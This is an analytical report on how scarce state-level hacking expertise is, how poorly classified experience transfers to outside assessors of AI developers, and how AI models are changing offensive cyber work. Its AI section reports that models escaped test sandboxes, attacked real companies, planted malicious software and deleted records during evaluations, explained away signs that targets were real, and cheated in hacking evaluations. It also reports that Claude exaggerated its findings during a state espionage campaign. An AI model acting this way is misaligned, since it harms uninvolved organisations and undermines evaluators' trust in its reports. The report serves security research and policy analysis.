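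### Why it may be smaller

People can hold a high rank or a cyber job title without having practical experience. FDD (2024), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, found American officers with "no experience behind a keyboard" commanding cyber units. The foundation wants a separate Cyber Force, so it has a reason to stress such failures. But Federal News Network also described operators and tool developers, whose jobs are the most hands-on, as among the Army's most pressing needs.

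The years of practice required also limit how many people have this expertise. Libicki and colleagues cite an estimate by Michael Assante and David Tobey that a capable cybersecurity professional needs at least 10,000 hours of practice. At 2,000 working hours a year, that takes five years. An American operator who leaves after training and one three-year assignment may not reach 10,000 hours, especially since time spent on administration and waiting for approval presumably doesn't count.

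Operators also attack hard targets less often than the size of the forces would suggest. RAND reserves its top level for a handful of operations, and Smeets says the best agencies use the easiest method that will work. An operator at one of these agencies could therefore spend years breaking into poorly defended networks with well-known techniques, and gain little experience that would help in judging an AI developer that aims at SL5. This is a good reason to prefer the lower half of the assumed range for hard-target experience.

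The same people can also appear in several counts. Paller's thousand experts moved between agencies and contractors, and each employer could list them as its own. Adding up the experts that the NSA, Cyber Command and the big contractors claim would therefore overstate the total.

For the United States, the reasons for a lower estimate seem somewhat stronger, because they concern experience, while contests and university courses mostly measure talent. The most plausible figure is a few hundred Americans with hands-on experience against hard targets, including those who have left government. More than 1,000 is possible if the NSA's share is high and skills last a long time. The worldwide total is much less certain, mainly because nobody outside China can say how many of its hackers have worked against well-defended networks. If China has several times as many as the United States, and Russia,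 Britain, Israel and a few others have somewhat fewer each, the total would be in the low thousands.

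## Why does classified experience transfer poorly to outside work?

Probably a few hundred Americans have hands-on experience against hard targets, and an AI developer can most easily hire those who have left government. But these hires can contribute less than their records suggest, because the law limits what they may say and much of what made them effective belonged to the agency.

### What a former operator may tell a client

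Americans who receive classified information sign secrecy agreements that bind them for life unless the government releases them in writing. These agreements have been broadly worded for decades. The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Victor L. Marchetti, Appellant* (1972) describes the one Victor Marchetti signed when he joined the CIA in 1955, in which he promised not to divulge classified information "in any way" outside his official duties without written permission. The court let the government enforce that promise except for information that was unclassified or that the government had officially disclosed.

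The documents Snowden leaked stayed classified after newspapers printed them, because a leak is not an official disclosure. If a client relies on one of them, a former NSA operator can't tell the client whether it is accurate.

Former staff must also submit some of their writing to their old agency before anyone else sees it. The leading case concerns Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee who published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it. The book's contents were unclassified, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had still breached his duty to the agency, and it awarded the government his proceeds. The Court noted that he had received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued.

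The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that the Court did not decide what agencies may require former staff to submit under this system, on what grounds they may refuse permission, or how quickly they must answer.

The duty can reach beyond books. The agreement for the most sensitive intelligence covers any writing about intelligence activities, even fiction, that the signer plans to show to someone without access. A consultant's report to an AI developer could be covered if it draws on secret work. Spoken advice usually gets no review, so the former operator has to decide on the spot what is safe to say, and a cautious one will probably say less than the law allows.

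Suppose a developer asks a former operator whether a separate network would keep a state away from its model weights. The operator can reply that the developer would do better to spend the money on securing its administrators' laptops. They can support this with published cases or, with permission, demonstrate a weakness in the developer's own systems. But they can't describe the operation that convinced them or say how often such networks failed, so the client gets a conclusion, often a good one, without the evidence behind it.

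Sometimes former agency employees can't share even their conclusions. If an agency has a secret way into a product, warning a client against that product may give the secret away.

Governments ask for similar trust when they blame another state for an attack. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) quotes Rob Joyce, who then ran the unit, as saying that officials can't be "fully transparent about everything we know and how we know it". But outsiders can check a government's many past accusations against evidence that emerges later, and few consultants have a public record like that.

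A client's staff can hear more only if they have clearances, the government agrees that they need the information, and they have somewhere secure to discuss it. The national security community could arrange this as part of the help that RAND thought SL5 would need.

### Foreign employers and export controls

US law also restricts which employers former intelligence staff may work for. In 2015, staff with access to the most sensitive intelligence only had to report work for a foreign government, and only for up to two years after leaving, according to FAS's *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress replaced that rule with much stricter ones in 2022.

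The current law, section 3073a in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, permanently bars people who held certain posts from security-related work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. For other foreign governments, the bar lasts 30 months. Agency heads choose the posts based on each post's level of access to sensitive sources and methods, and the law covers contractors and military staff on assignment as well as permanent employees. Former staff must report such foreign work every year, with no end date. Violators can face up to five years in prison.

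An agency head can waive either bar for up to five years at a time if the job won't harm national security. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, the government believes some foreign jobs may even advance American interests.

None of this stops a former operator from working for a private American AI developer. A minority investment by a foreign sovereign wealth fund probably wouldn't change that, because the law applies to companies that a foreign government controls, or finances wholly or in major part. But someone who left a designated NSA post last year would probably need a waiver to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, because it is part of a foreign government and works on national security.

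The law also came too late to cover many veterans. The 30-month bar applies only to people who held a designated post on or after 15 March 2022, and the permanent bar has a later start date.

Export controls depend on what someone shares and with whom. American rules treat some intrusion tools, and help in using them, as military exports. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. AI developers employ many foreign engineers, so a former operator could need a licence to explain a controlled tool to one of their teams. General advice on defence mostly falls outside the rules, as does published information. The controls therefore hinder teaching about attack tools more than they hinder assessing a developer's security.

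### What stays at the agency

Smeets lists five elements of offensive capability, and people are the only one that can legally move to an outside employer. Peter Williams also took tools, and he went to prison for it. When operators leave an agency, its tools and much of its knowledge of particular targets stay behind. An operator who has spent ten years inside a foreign ministry's network won't know from that work how an AI developer's network is arranged, but will know how to learn an unfamiliar network.

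Operators who leave an agency also lose the time it gave them to wait. Joyce described his unit's approach as "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in", according to Ferran. One of his examples, as Markman summarizes it in *Fast-Forward*, was a supplier who asks for special access to fix a problem over a weekend. An agency can wait for that weekend because it pays people for years whether or not they succeed, but a former operator hired by a developer for a six-week test can't. If the operator fails to get in during the test, that is only weak evidence of what their old unit could do in two years.

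The effect of compartmentation is harder to test because outsiders can't see what colleagues kept from each other, but it seems to depend a lot on the job. At Trenchant, Williams seems to have had much wider access than the developers under him. Managers and administrators may therefore know best how the parts of an operation fit together, but a manager may have gone years without working inside a target's network. An AI developer might learn more from one former manager and one recent operator than from two people with the same background.

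Specialists would know little about some parts of an AI developer even without secrecy rules. Someone who spent a career on phone exploits, for instance, may know nothing about large computing clusters. Clusters built to train frontier models are also fairly new, so operators who left government before about 2020 probably never worked against one.

### How fast the knowledge ages

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly intrusion skills fade after someone leaves an agency, but there are figures for how long exploits last. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and the flaws behind them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The average is probably shorter now, because the exploits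 dated from 2002 to 2016 and the biggest software companies have since become quicker at finding and fixing flaws.

A former operator's memory of particular flaws could therefore be partly wrong within two years, while some of it stays accurate for ten. The operator cannot legally ask the agency which parts are still true.

People also get worse at things they stop doing. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of many kinds of skill. The average loss was close to zero right after training but reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, and skills declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. The review wasn't about hackers, and most former operators who stay in security keep practising some of their skills. They are likely to lose the most skill at work they can't easily do outside government, such as staying hidden from defenders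 for months.

The middle estimate of the American headcount assumed that skills last four years after someone leaves. Four years seems reasonable for knowledge of products but may be too short for general judgement about how networks fail.

### What bomb designers could not write down

The best evidence on why secret expertise is hard to move comes from nuclear weapons. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie presents research he and Graham Spinardi first published in 1995. To find out whether written knowledge was enough to design a bomb, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several countries' programmes.

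Nuclear weapons designers said in interviews that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Computer models left out important physics, so designers had to judge when to trust them. They learned to do so by working beside senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. The interviewees estimated that the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

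Britain's first atomic bomb is the closest parallel to hiring veterans. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, some in central roles. When Britain set out to copy the American bomb in 1947, these veterans helped write a manual from memory. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. Explosive parts shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Building the copy took five years, longer than building the original.

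Missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Britain also had less money for producing plutonium, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. Soviet scientists had no Los Alamos veterans, only a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they had Stalin's full support and took four years. Resources may have mattered as much as experienced people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that designers had a reason to stress judgement, since it was an argument against a nuclear test ban. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computing experts denied that judgement mattered.

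Bomb designers learned by working beside experienced people and seeing what went wrong, and state hackers probably learn in much the same way. The designers' judgement was also partly collective, because senior colleagues reviewed every proposal and rejected most of them. Hackers who leave an agency similarly lose the colleagues who would have spotted their mistakes.

In other ways, hacking expertise is easier to transfer than bomb design. The Soviet Union needed a new industry to use Fuchs's description of the bomb, but anyone can copy software perfectly. In 2017, the WannaCry attackers used a stolen NSA exploit within a month of its release. Practice is also much easier, since a hacker can try an idea a hundred times in an afternoon on a private machine. And thousands of people look for software flaws legally and publish their methods, while bomb designers have no civilian equivalent.

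The comparison also understates one difficulty. Plutonium behaves as it did in 1945, but an iPhone doesn't behave as it did five years ago.

An AI developer wants a former operator to show it where its defences are weak, not to build the equivalent of a bomb. The kind of knowledge the British team did bring home, of the main parts and how they work together, may be enough to help with that.

### Project Raven

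In January 2019, Reuters reported that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a secret hacking programme that spied on foreign governments, militants and human rights activists for the United Arab Emirates. CyberPoint, an American contractor, initially ran the programme under a US export licence. DarkMatter, an Emirati company, took over in 2016 and kept some of the people.

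According to Reuters, the Americans found weaknesses in the targets' systems, built or bought the tools and helped monitor the results, but an Emirati usually launched the attack. From 2016 the team used a tool called Karma to break into the iPhones of hundreds of people. By the end of 2017, Apple's updates had made Karma much less effective.

The Americans brought skill and a way of organising operations. The Emirates supplied money, targets and protection under Emirati law, and outside companies supplied exploits. There is no public evidence that the team took tools from the NSA.

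Raven is the strongest evidence that this expertise can move, because the former staff did much of their old work for a new government. But most of its known victims were individual phone users with no security team watching for intruders. The case doesn't show that the same group could have spent a year inside a well-defended company.

American authorities were slow to respond. In 2021 federal prosecutors charged three former members of the team with breaking export-control and hacking laws, over work that had continued until 2019. The three agreed to pay a combined total of almost $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress tightened the rules on foreign employment the following year.

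### Companies founded by Unit 8200 veterans

Israel's Unit 8200 has produced the founders of some of the world's largest security companies. SecurityWeek's *From IDF to Inc* names Check Point, which two of the unit's veterans founded with a third person in 1993, and Palo Alto Networks, whose founder, Nir Zuk, served there too. Israel Desks' *Silicon Valley’s Hot Talent Pipeline Is an Israeli Army Unit*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that at least five US-listed companies founded by Unit 8200 veterans were together worth about $160 billion. Calcalist's *Unit 81* found that about 100 people who served in that technology unit between 2003 and 2010 had since founded 50 companies.

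The founders mostly talk about training, confidence and contacts. Lior Div, co-founder of Cybereason, told SecurityWeek that he had ten developers reporting to him by age 19. Boris Vaynberg, whose company Solebit drew 95 percent of its research staff from military technology units, said members of Unit 8200 learn attackers' techniques by using them. Battery Ventures, an investment firm, says technology sometimes moves directly from the unit to a company, but many founders rely on more general ideas and processes. A founder who had taken secret technology probably wouldn't admit it.

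Selection probably explains part of the success of Unit 8200's veterans. The unit tests draftees and gets one of the first picks, so many of its veterans might have built good companies without ever doing secret work. *Military Capital in the Israeli Hi-Tech Industry* (Swed and Butler, 2013) supports this. It reports that 90 percent of the industry's workers were military veterans, compared with about 60 percent of the population. About 60 percent of the workers had served in combat or technological units, which take only a fifth of the army's personnel.

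Combat soldiers don't learn to hack, so employers must value something else in them. Swed and Butler point to social ties and shared habits as well as skills. They quote a manager who recruited people from his old unit "regardless of the expertise" because they learned fast and were loyal. A founder complained that unit veterans were an advantage in a start-up but a liability once the company grew.

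Colleagues who leave together can keep some of the collective judgement that one person leaving alone would lose, because they already know who is good at what and can check each other's work. This is easier in Israel, where conscripts leave young and in large numbers. SecurityWeek contrasts them with retired British officials, who it says may become consultants but rarely bring new ideas. That is one journalist's generalisation, and many American military operators also leave early.

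Most of the companies sell defensive products. Their success is good evidence that people who learned to attack can build defences customers want, but much weaker evidence that those defences would stop a top-tier state, because few customers would know if such a state had got past them.

### Rob Joyce's advice to defenders

On 27 January 2016, Joyce spoke at a security conference in San Francisco about how to frustrate state hackers. He was still running the NSA's hacking unit, so he had both current knowledge and official permission to speak, a combination few former operators would have.

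Much of Joyce's advice was familiar. He told companies to learn what is on their networks, turn off services they don't need, limit access to data, install fixes quickly and have someone watch for anomalies. Kerner (2016), in *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation-State Attackers*, reports that Joyce himself said one of these tips wasn't new. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found the talk interesting but "nothing really surprising". Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, called the advice "part common sense" and noted that Joyce hadn't mentioned a well-known technique his unit used.

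Some of the advice in Joyce's talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016) may not come from his experience as an attacker, and a career defender could have given much of it. According to his conference biography, he was deputy director of the NSA's defensive directorate before he took over the agency's hacking unit in 2013.

Joyce's position added a sense of priority. He said that persistence would get attackers into any large network without the zero-days many people thought states depended on, often by easier and less risky routes. Schneier passes on another point, noticed by the researcher Nicholas Weaver, that state hackers have trouble with one-way monitoring systems because defenders can later see what happened. This is useful to a company deciding what to buy first, though the company has to take Joyce's word for it.

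Schneier guessed that the NSA allowed the talk because it believed the advice would hinder other countries' hackers more than its own. If he was right, a company that followed all of it would still be exposed to the best attackers.

More than ten years later, Joyce's general advice still holds, but one specific tip is out of date. Joyce recommended the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit, a security tool that Microsoft stopped supporting in July 2018 after building many of its protections into Windows.

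### What a new employer has to supply

| Case | What moved | What the new setting supplied |
|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | Knowledge of the components and the principle | Factories, materials and thousands of staff |
| Project Raven | Skill and a way of organising operations | Money, targets, legal protection and bought exploits |
| Unit 8200 companies | Training, contacts and shared habits | Investment, customers and more veterans |
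| Joyce's talk | Advice and a sense of priority | People to carry it out |

Experience was most useful where the new setting could replace what the old employer had provided. An AI developer can do some of this by giving former operators permission to attack its network, a map of that network and a copy of its systems to practise on, and by hiring several people who have worked together before. In those conditions, skill at finding flaws and judgement about where an attacker would look first should transfer well.

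The developer can't supply an agency's stock of tools, its access to communications networks or its patience to work for years. It also can't give former staff permission to explain how they know what they know. Knowledge of what the strongest states can do today transfers worst, because it is secret, divided among many people and soon out of date. Former operators are therefore more reliable when they point out a weakness, which the developer can check, than when they say that a state couldn't get in.

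## Is AI making this expertise less scarce?

An AI developer that can't hire a former operator can now use an AI model for part of that work. By December 2026, the best models could find serious flaws in widely used software, write exploits for them, and take over simulated company networks without human help. But no public evidence shows a model staying hidden for months in a network whose owner is looking for intruders, and a model can't walk into a building or befriend an administrator.

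The table lists each job in the hypothetical theft of model weights. The entries on testing, servers, approval and insiders are inferences, because the main public tests don't cover those jobs.

| Job | What AI can do in late 2026 | What still needs people, secret access or physical presence |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting analyst | Map a target's systems and sort large amounts of data | Choosing the target, and intercepting communications |
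| Vulnerability researcher and exploit developer | Much of the work, for many products | Deciding which flaws to save for which operation |
| Tester | Run and repeat tests | An accurate copy of the target's equipment |
| Infrastructure staff | Write software and configure servers | Obtaining servers that nobody can link to the state |
| Lawyers and senior officials | Draft documents | Legal authority, and responsibility for the decision |
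| Operator | Most steps in a weakly defended network, and all of them in one hardened simulation | Judging when to stop, and staying hidden from alert defenders |
| Human-intelligence officer | Research people and write messages | Meeting, recruiting and protecting an insider |

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

AI has changed exploit writing the most. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to companies that could fix the flaws, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026).

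Anthropic also compared how well Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so taking over a real computer would have required further exploits.

In a later test, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Those hours aren't directly comparable with the six to eighteen months people need for a major exploit, which include finding an unknown flaw. But faster exploits give an AI developer much less time to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

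The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, on every attempt, so the tests were too short to show the limit of its ability.

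Scores like these may be somewhat inflated, since AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Break-ins at real companies are stronger evidence. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model in that month's Hugging Face incident finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws on its own and breaking into another organisation's live network.

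### Working inside a network

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state using AI to do operators' work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

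Anthropic estimated from the volume and pace of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding a way in and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore worked roughly 20 to 30 times as long as the person in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate implies that Claude did only four to nine times as much work as people did, presumably because people also chose targets and checked results. Even at that lower ratio, one experienced operator could supervise several intrusions at once.

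People still made the riskiest decisions. They chose which organisations to target, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

This wasn't a top-tier operation. The group relied mostly on publicly available tools and sent thousands of requests, several per second, through a company that could read them. A top-tier agency would more likely run a model on its own computers, where no supplier could see the requests. The case is therefore good evidence of what a state could do with a commercial model in 2025, but we can infer little from it about what the best agencies do now.

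Models have since become much better at this work. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company network with weak defences. The attack takes 32 steps, and the model starts with access to the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. At that time the ranges had no active defenders and, as AISI acknowledged, no penalty for setting off alerts.

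AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI tested all three with their hacking safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

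The NCSC treated the result as a warning. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Models went from first completing an attack on a weakly defended simulation to reliably succeeding against a hardened one in less than eight months. A simulated attack is still much shorter than a real top-tier operation, so the result can't show whether a model could remain in a network for a year while people hunted for it.

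### Break-ins during tests

Models have also attacked real organisations by accident, and showed poor judgement when they did. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

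In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a state operation, the same mistake would have given the wrong victim a reason to call investigators.

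Anthropic concluded that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that case. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents independently.

None of the models tried to conceal what it had done, but none had been told to, so the incidents show little about how well they could hide. An intrusion can go unnoticed for months even when there is a full record of it. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

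Other developers and testers had similar accidents. AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Apart from the OpenAI case, the break-ins are better evidence that the models are persistent than that they have rare skill.

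### Insiders, physical access and concealment

AI has the least effect on the use of spies and physical access, where top-tier attackers stand out most by RAND's scores. AI can help a recruiter study hundreds of employees and draft convincing messages, but someone still has to win an employee's trust, pay them and keep them from being caught.

Concealment may be hard for AI to learn because developers have far fewer clear results to train on than they do for exploit writing. A model can try an exploit thousands of times and see at once whether it works, so exploit writing is well suited to automated practice. But an operator trying to stay hidden may not learn for months that a defender noticed something odd, or may never learn which action gave the operation away.

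That obstacle may be temporary. A developer or a state could train models against simulated defenders, including AI ones, and score the models on how long they avoid detection. How well the skill carried over to a real company would depend on how closely the simulated defenders matched the company's own. Agencies with decades of records about which operations failed, and why, would have an advantage in building a realistic simulation.

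### AI developers as holders of the expertise

AI developers now hold some of this expertise, both in their models and in what those models discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

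On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both still decided to switch their own systems to those standards several years earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

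Britain confirmed the finding before the companies made their statement. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA or GCHQ already knew of the weaknesses, since neither would likely admit it.

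The two companies now handle this knowledge much as an agency would. They told the US government first, consulted it about what to disclose and when, limited access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Independent experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and an employee who knows may be no freer to discuss it than a former NSA operator.

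AI developers also see how attackers use their models. Incident responders rarely learn about failed attempts, but Anthropic could follow the Chinese group's use of Claude even against organisations the group never got into. A developer can't see this activity when a state uses another company's model or its own.

AI developers mainly lack experience of running long, secret operations. Their staff can give a model a target and measure whether it gets in, but they have no lawful way to practise hiding in a foreign company's network for years. Unless they hire former operators, their expertise is strongest in security flaws, exploits and cryptography.

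Model weights become more valuable to a thief as models get better at hacking. Peter Williams sold exploits that skilled engineers would soon have had to update. A stolen model could do much of that updating itself, and the thief could remove its safeguards and run as many copies as their computers could handle. A developer whose models are good at hacking may therefore need better security.

### Skill that anyone can buy

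One reading of these results is that scarce expertise is becoming something people can buy. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. They said organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's summary of their letter, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell AI models or security services, but AISI's results also suggest that hacking expertise is becoming easier to obtain.

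For now, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers. Security teams can now apply to an Anthropic programme with three levels of access, and the company is moving Project Glasswing's members into one of those levels.

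These limits may not hold for long. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model able to solve Zero Energy would arrive in the first half of 2027. AISI warned that the pattern might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. In a joint test, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading US models.

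Assessors would gain too. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and it found and fixed several real problems. An assessor with similar access could repeat this kind of search whenever an AI developer changed its systems, which no small group of former operators could do. The developer can also check each weakness the model reports, so nobody has to rely on the assessor's reputation.

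### Judgement that stays rare

The other reading is that AI makes exploits easier to produce while the rest of the work stays hard. Investigators' findings so far support this. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. These findings fit Smeets's view that exploits are the least important part of an offensive capability, though they cover only detected attacks.

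States gain from AI as well. Booz Allen Hamilton mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The company sells cyber services to the US government and argues for more spending on offensive AI, so its account needs independent confirmation. Whether or not that case is confirmed, a state can combine a model with intercepted communications, human agents and stolen data that no assessor can buy. Even if everyone gets better at writing exploits, the strongest attackers will keep these other advantages.

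Defenders may benefit less from AI at first. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they could not yet use it as freely as attackers. Still, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, and each one can disable an exploit that a state was saving.

Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different jobs. DeSombre Bernsen's estimate that people in the "low hundreds" could write such exploits well is no longer a good guide to how many organisations can get one. That matters especially to an AI developer that has already fixed every known flaw. Judging by Zero Energy, operators' skill inside a network is also becoming easier to obtain. But the estimate of a few hundred Americans with hands-on experience against hard targets hasn't changed. Nothing published shows that a model can replace their judgement about insiders, suppliers and concealment.

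### Evidence that would settle it

A long test against real defenders would best answer this question. Suppose ordinary security testers and former state operators each get the same AI model and ten attempts to stay in a well-defended network for 90 days. If the testers succeed seven times and the former operators eight, experience adds little, and an assessor can buy most of the expertise it needs. If the testers succeed once and the former operators seven times, judgement is still scarce. A third set of attempts by the model alone would show how much each group adds to it. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, so it may be able to run a shorter version of this test.

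Investigators' cases would provide a second check. If criminals and weaker states start getting into hard targets with new zero-days and staying for months, the skill has spread well beyond the top agencies. If the number of attacks keeps rising but nearly all still use known weaknesses, AI has mainly made ordinary hacking easier. Prices would help too, because brokers should pay less for exploits if models can write them. Pay for experienced operators should fall only if models can also do the rest of their job.

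## Must an assessor of an AI developer have attacked at state level?

If judgement about insiders, suppliers and concealment is still rare, assessors of an AI developer may need people who have it. Auditors and commercial red teams mostly employ people who have tested company networks with the owner's permission, and probably few of these people have broken into a network for a state. Proposals for assessing AI developers differ on whether assessors need that experience.

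### The case for requiring it

Harris and Harris (2025), who run the AI and national security consultancy Gladstone AI, argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an assessor largely does need experience of carrying out state-level attacks. They say the most serious weaknesses in AI data centres "can only be identified and mitigated by intelligence, defense, and national security agencies", because these agencies have sensitive data and experience of both carrying out and stopping such attacks.

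The report took a year and drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former hackers who had run state campaigns. It argues that states' methods are more advanced than the companies that build data centres, chips and AI models can know, so these companies may be defending against the wrong things. A former Mossad hacker interviewed for the report said that even people who understand cybersecurity and have read RAND's report underestimate how hard SL5 would be to achieve. RAND's finding that some senior security professionals didn't know of certain state tools partly supports this.

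In the main example, Harris and Harris visited a data centre in November 2024 with former special-forces operators and intelligence professionals. The site housed AI computing clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. The visitors asked who made the fire alarms, which company built the data centre and where the minerals in the AI chips were processed. They also saw a way to destroy a key component. One operator put the cost at under $20,000 if the attackers already had the parts they needed. The data centre's security lead estimated that getting back online would take a year, or six months at least.

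Harris and Harris say that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. Each dollar spent on the attack would idle roughly $67,000 to $100,000 worth of data centre. They say every widely cited security assessment they know of had overlooked the threat. One operator thought cheap, simple add-ons would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

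Readers can't check any of this, because the published report blacks out the component, the method and much of the security lead's answer. It also randomises the length of every redaction, so nobody can tell how much text is missing. There is good reason for the redactions, since publishing a cheap way to disable a data centre would help anyone who wanted to try it. But they leave an outside engineer unable to judge whether the attack would work, whether the guards would have stopped it, or what the parts would cost.

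Even if every figure is right, the visit supports a narrower conclusion than the one Harris and Harris draw. The operators described sabotage, whereas a thief who wants model weights needs the data centre to keep running. No one sent ordinary security engineers through the same building to see whether they would spot the same weakness. The visit is decent evidence that people who have attacked buildings notice things the owners miss, but it does little to show that nobody else could notice them.

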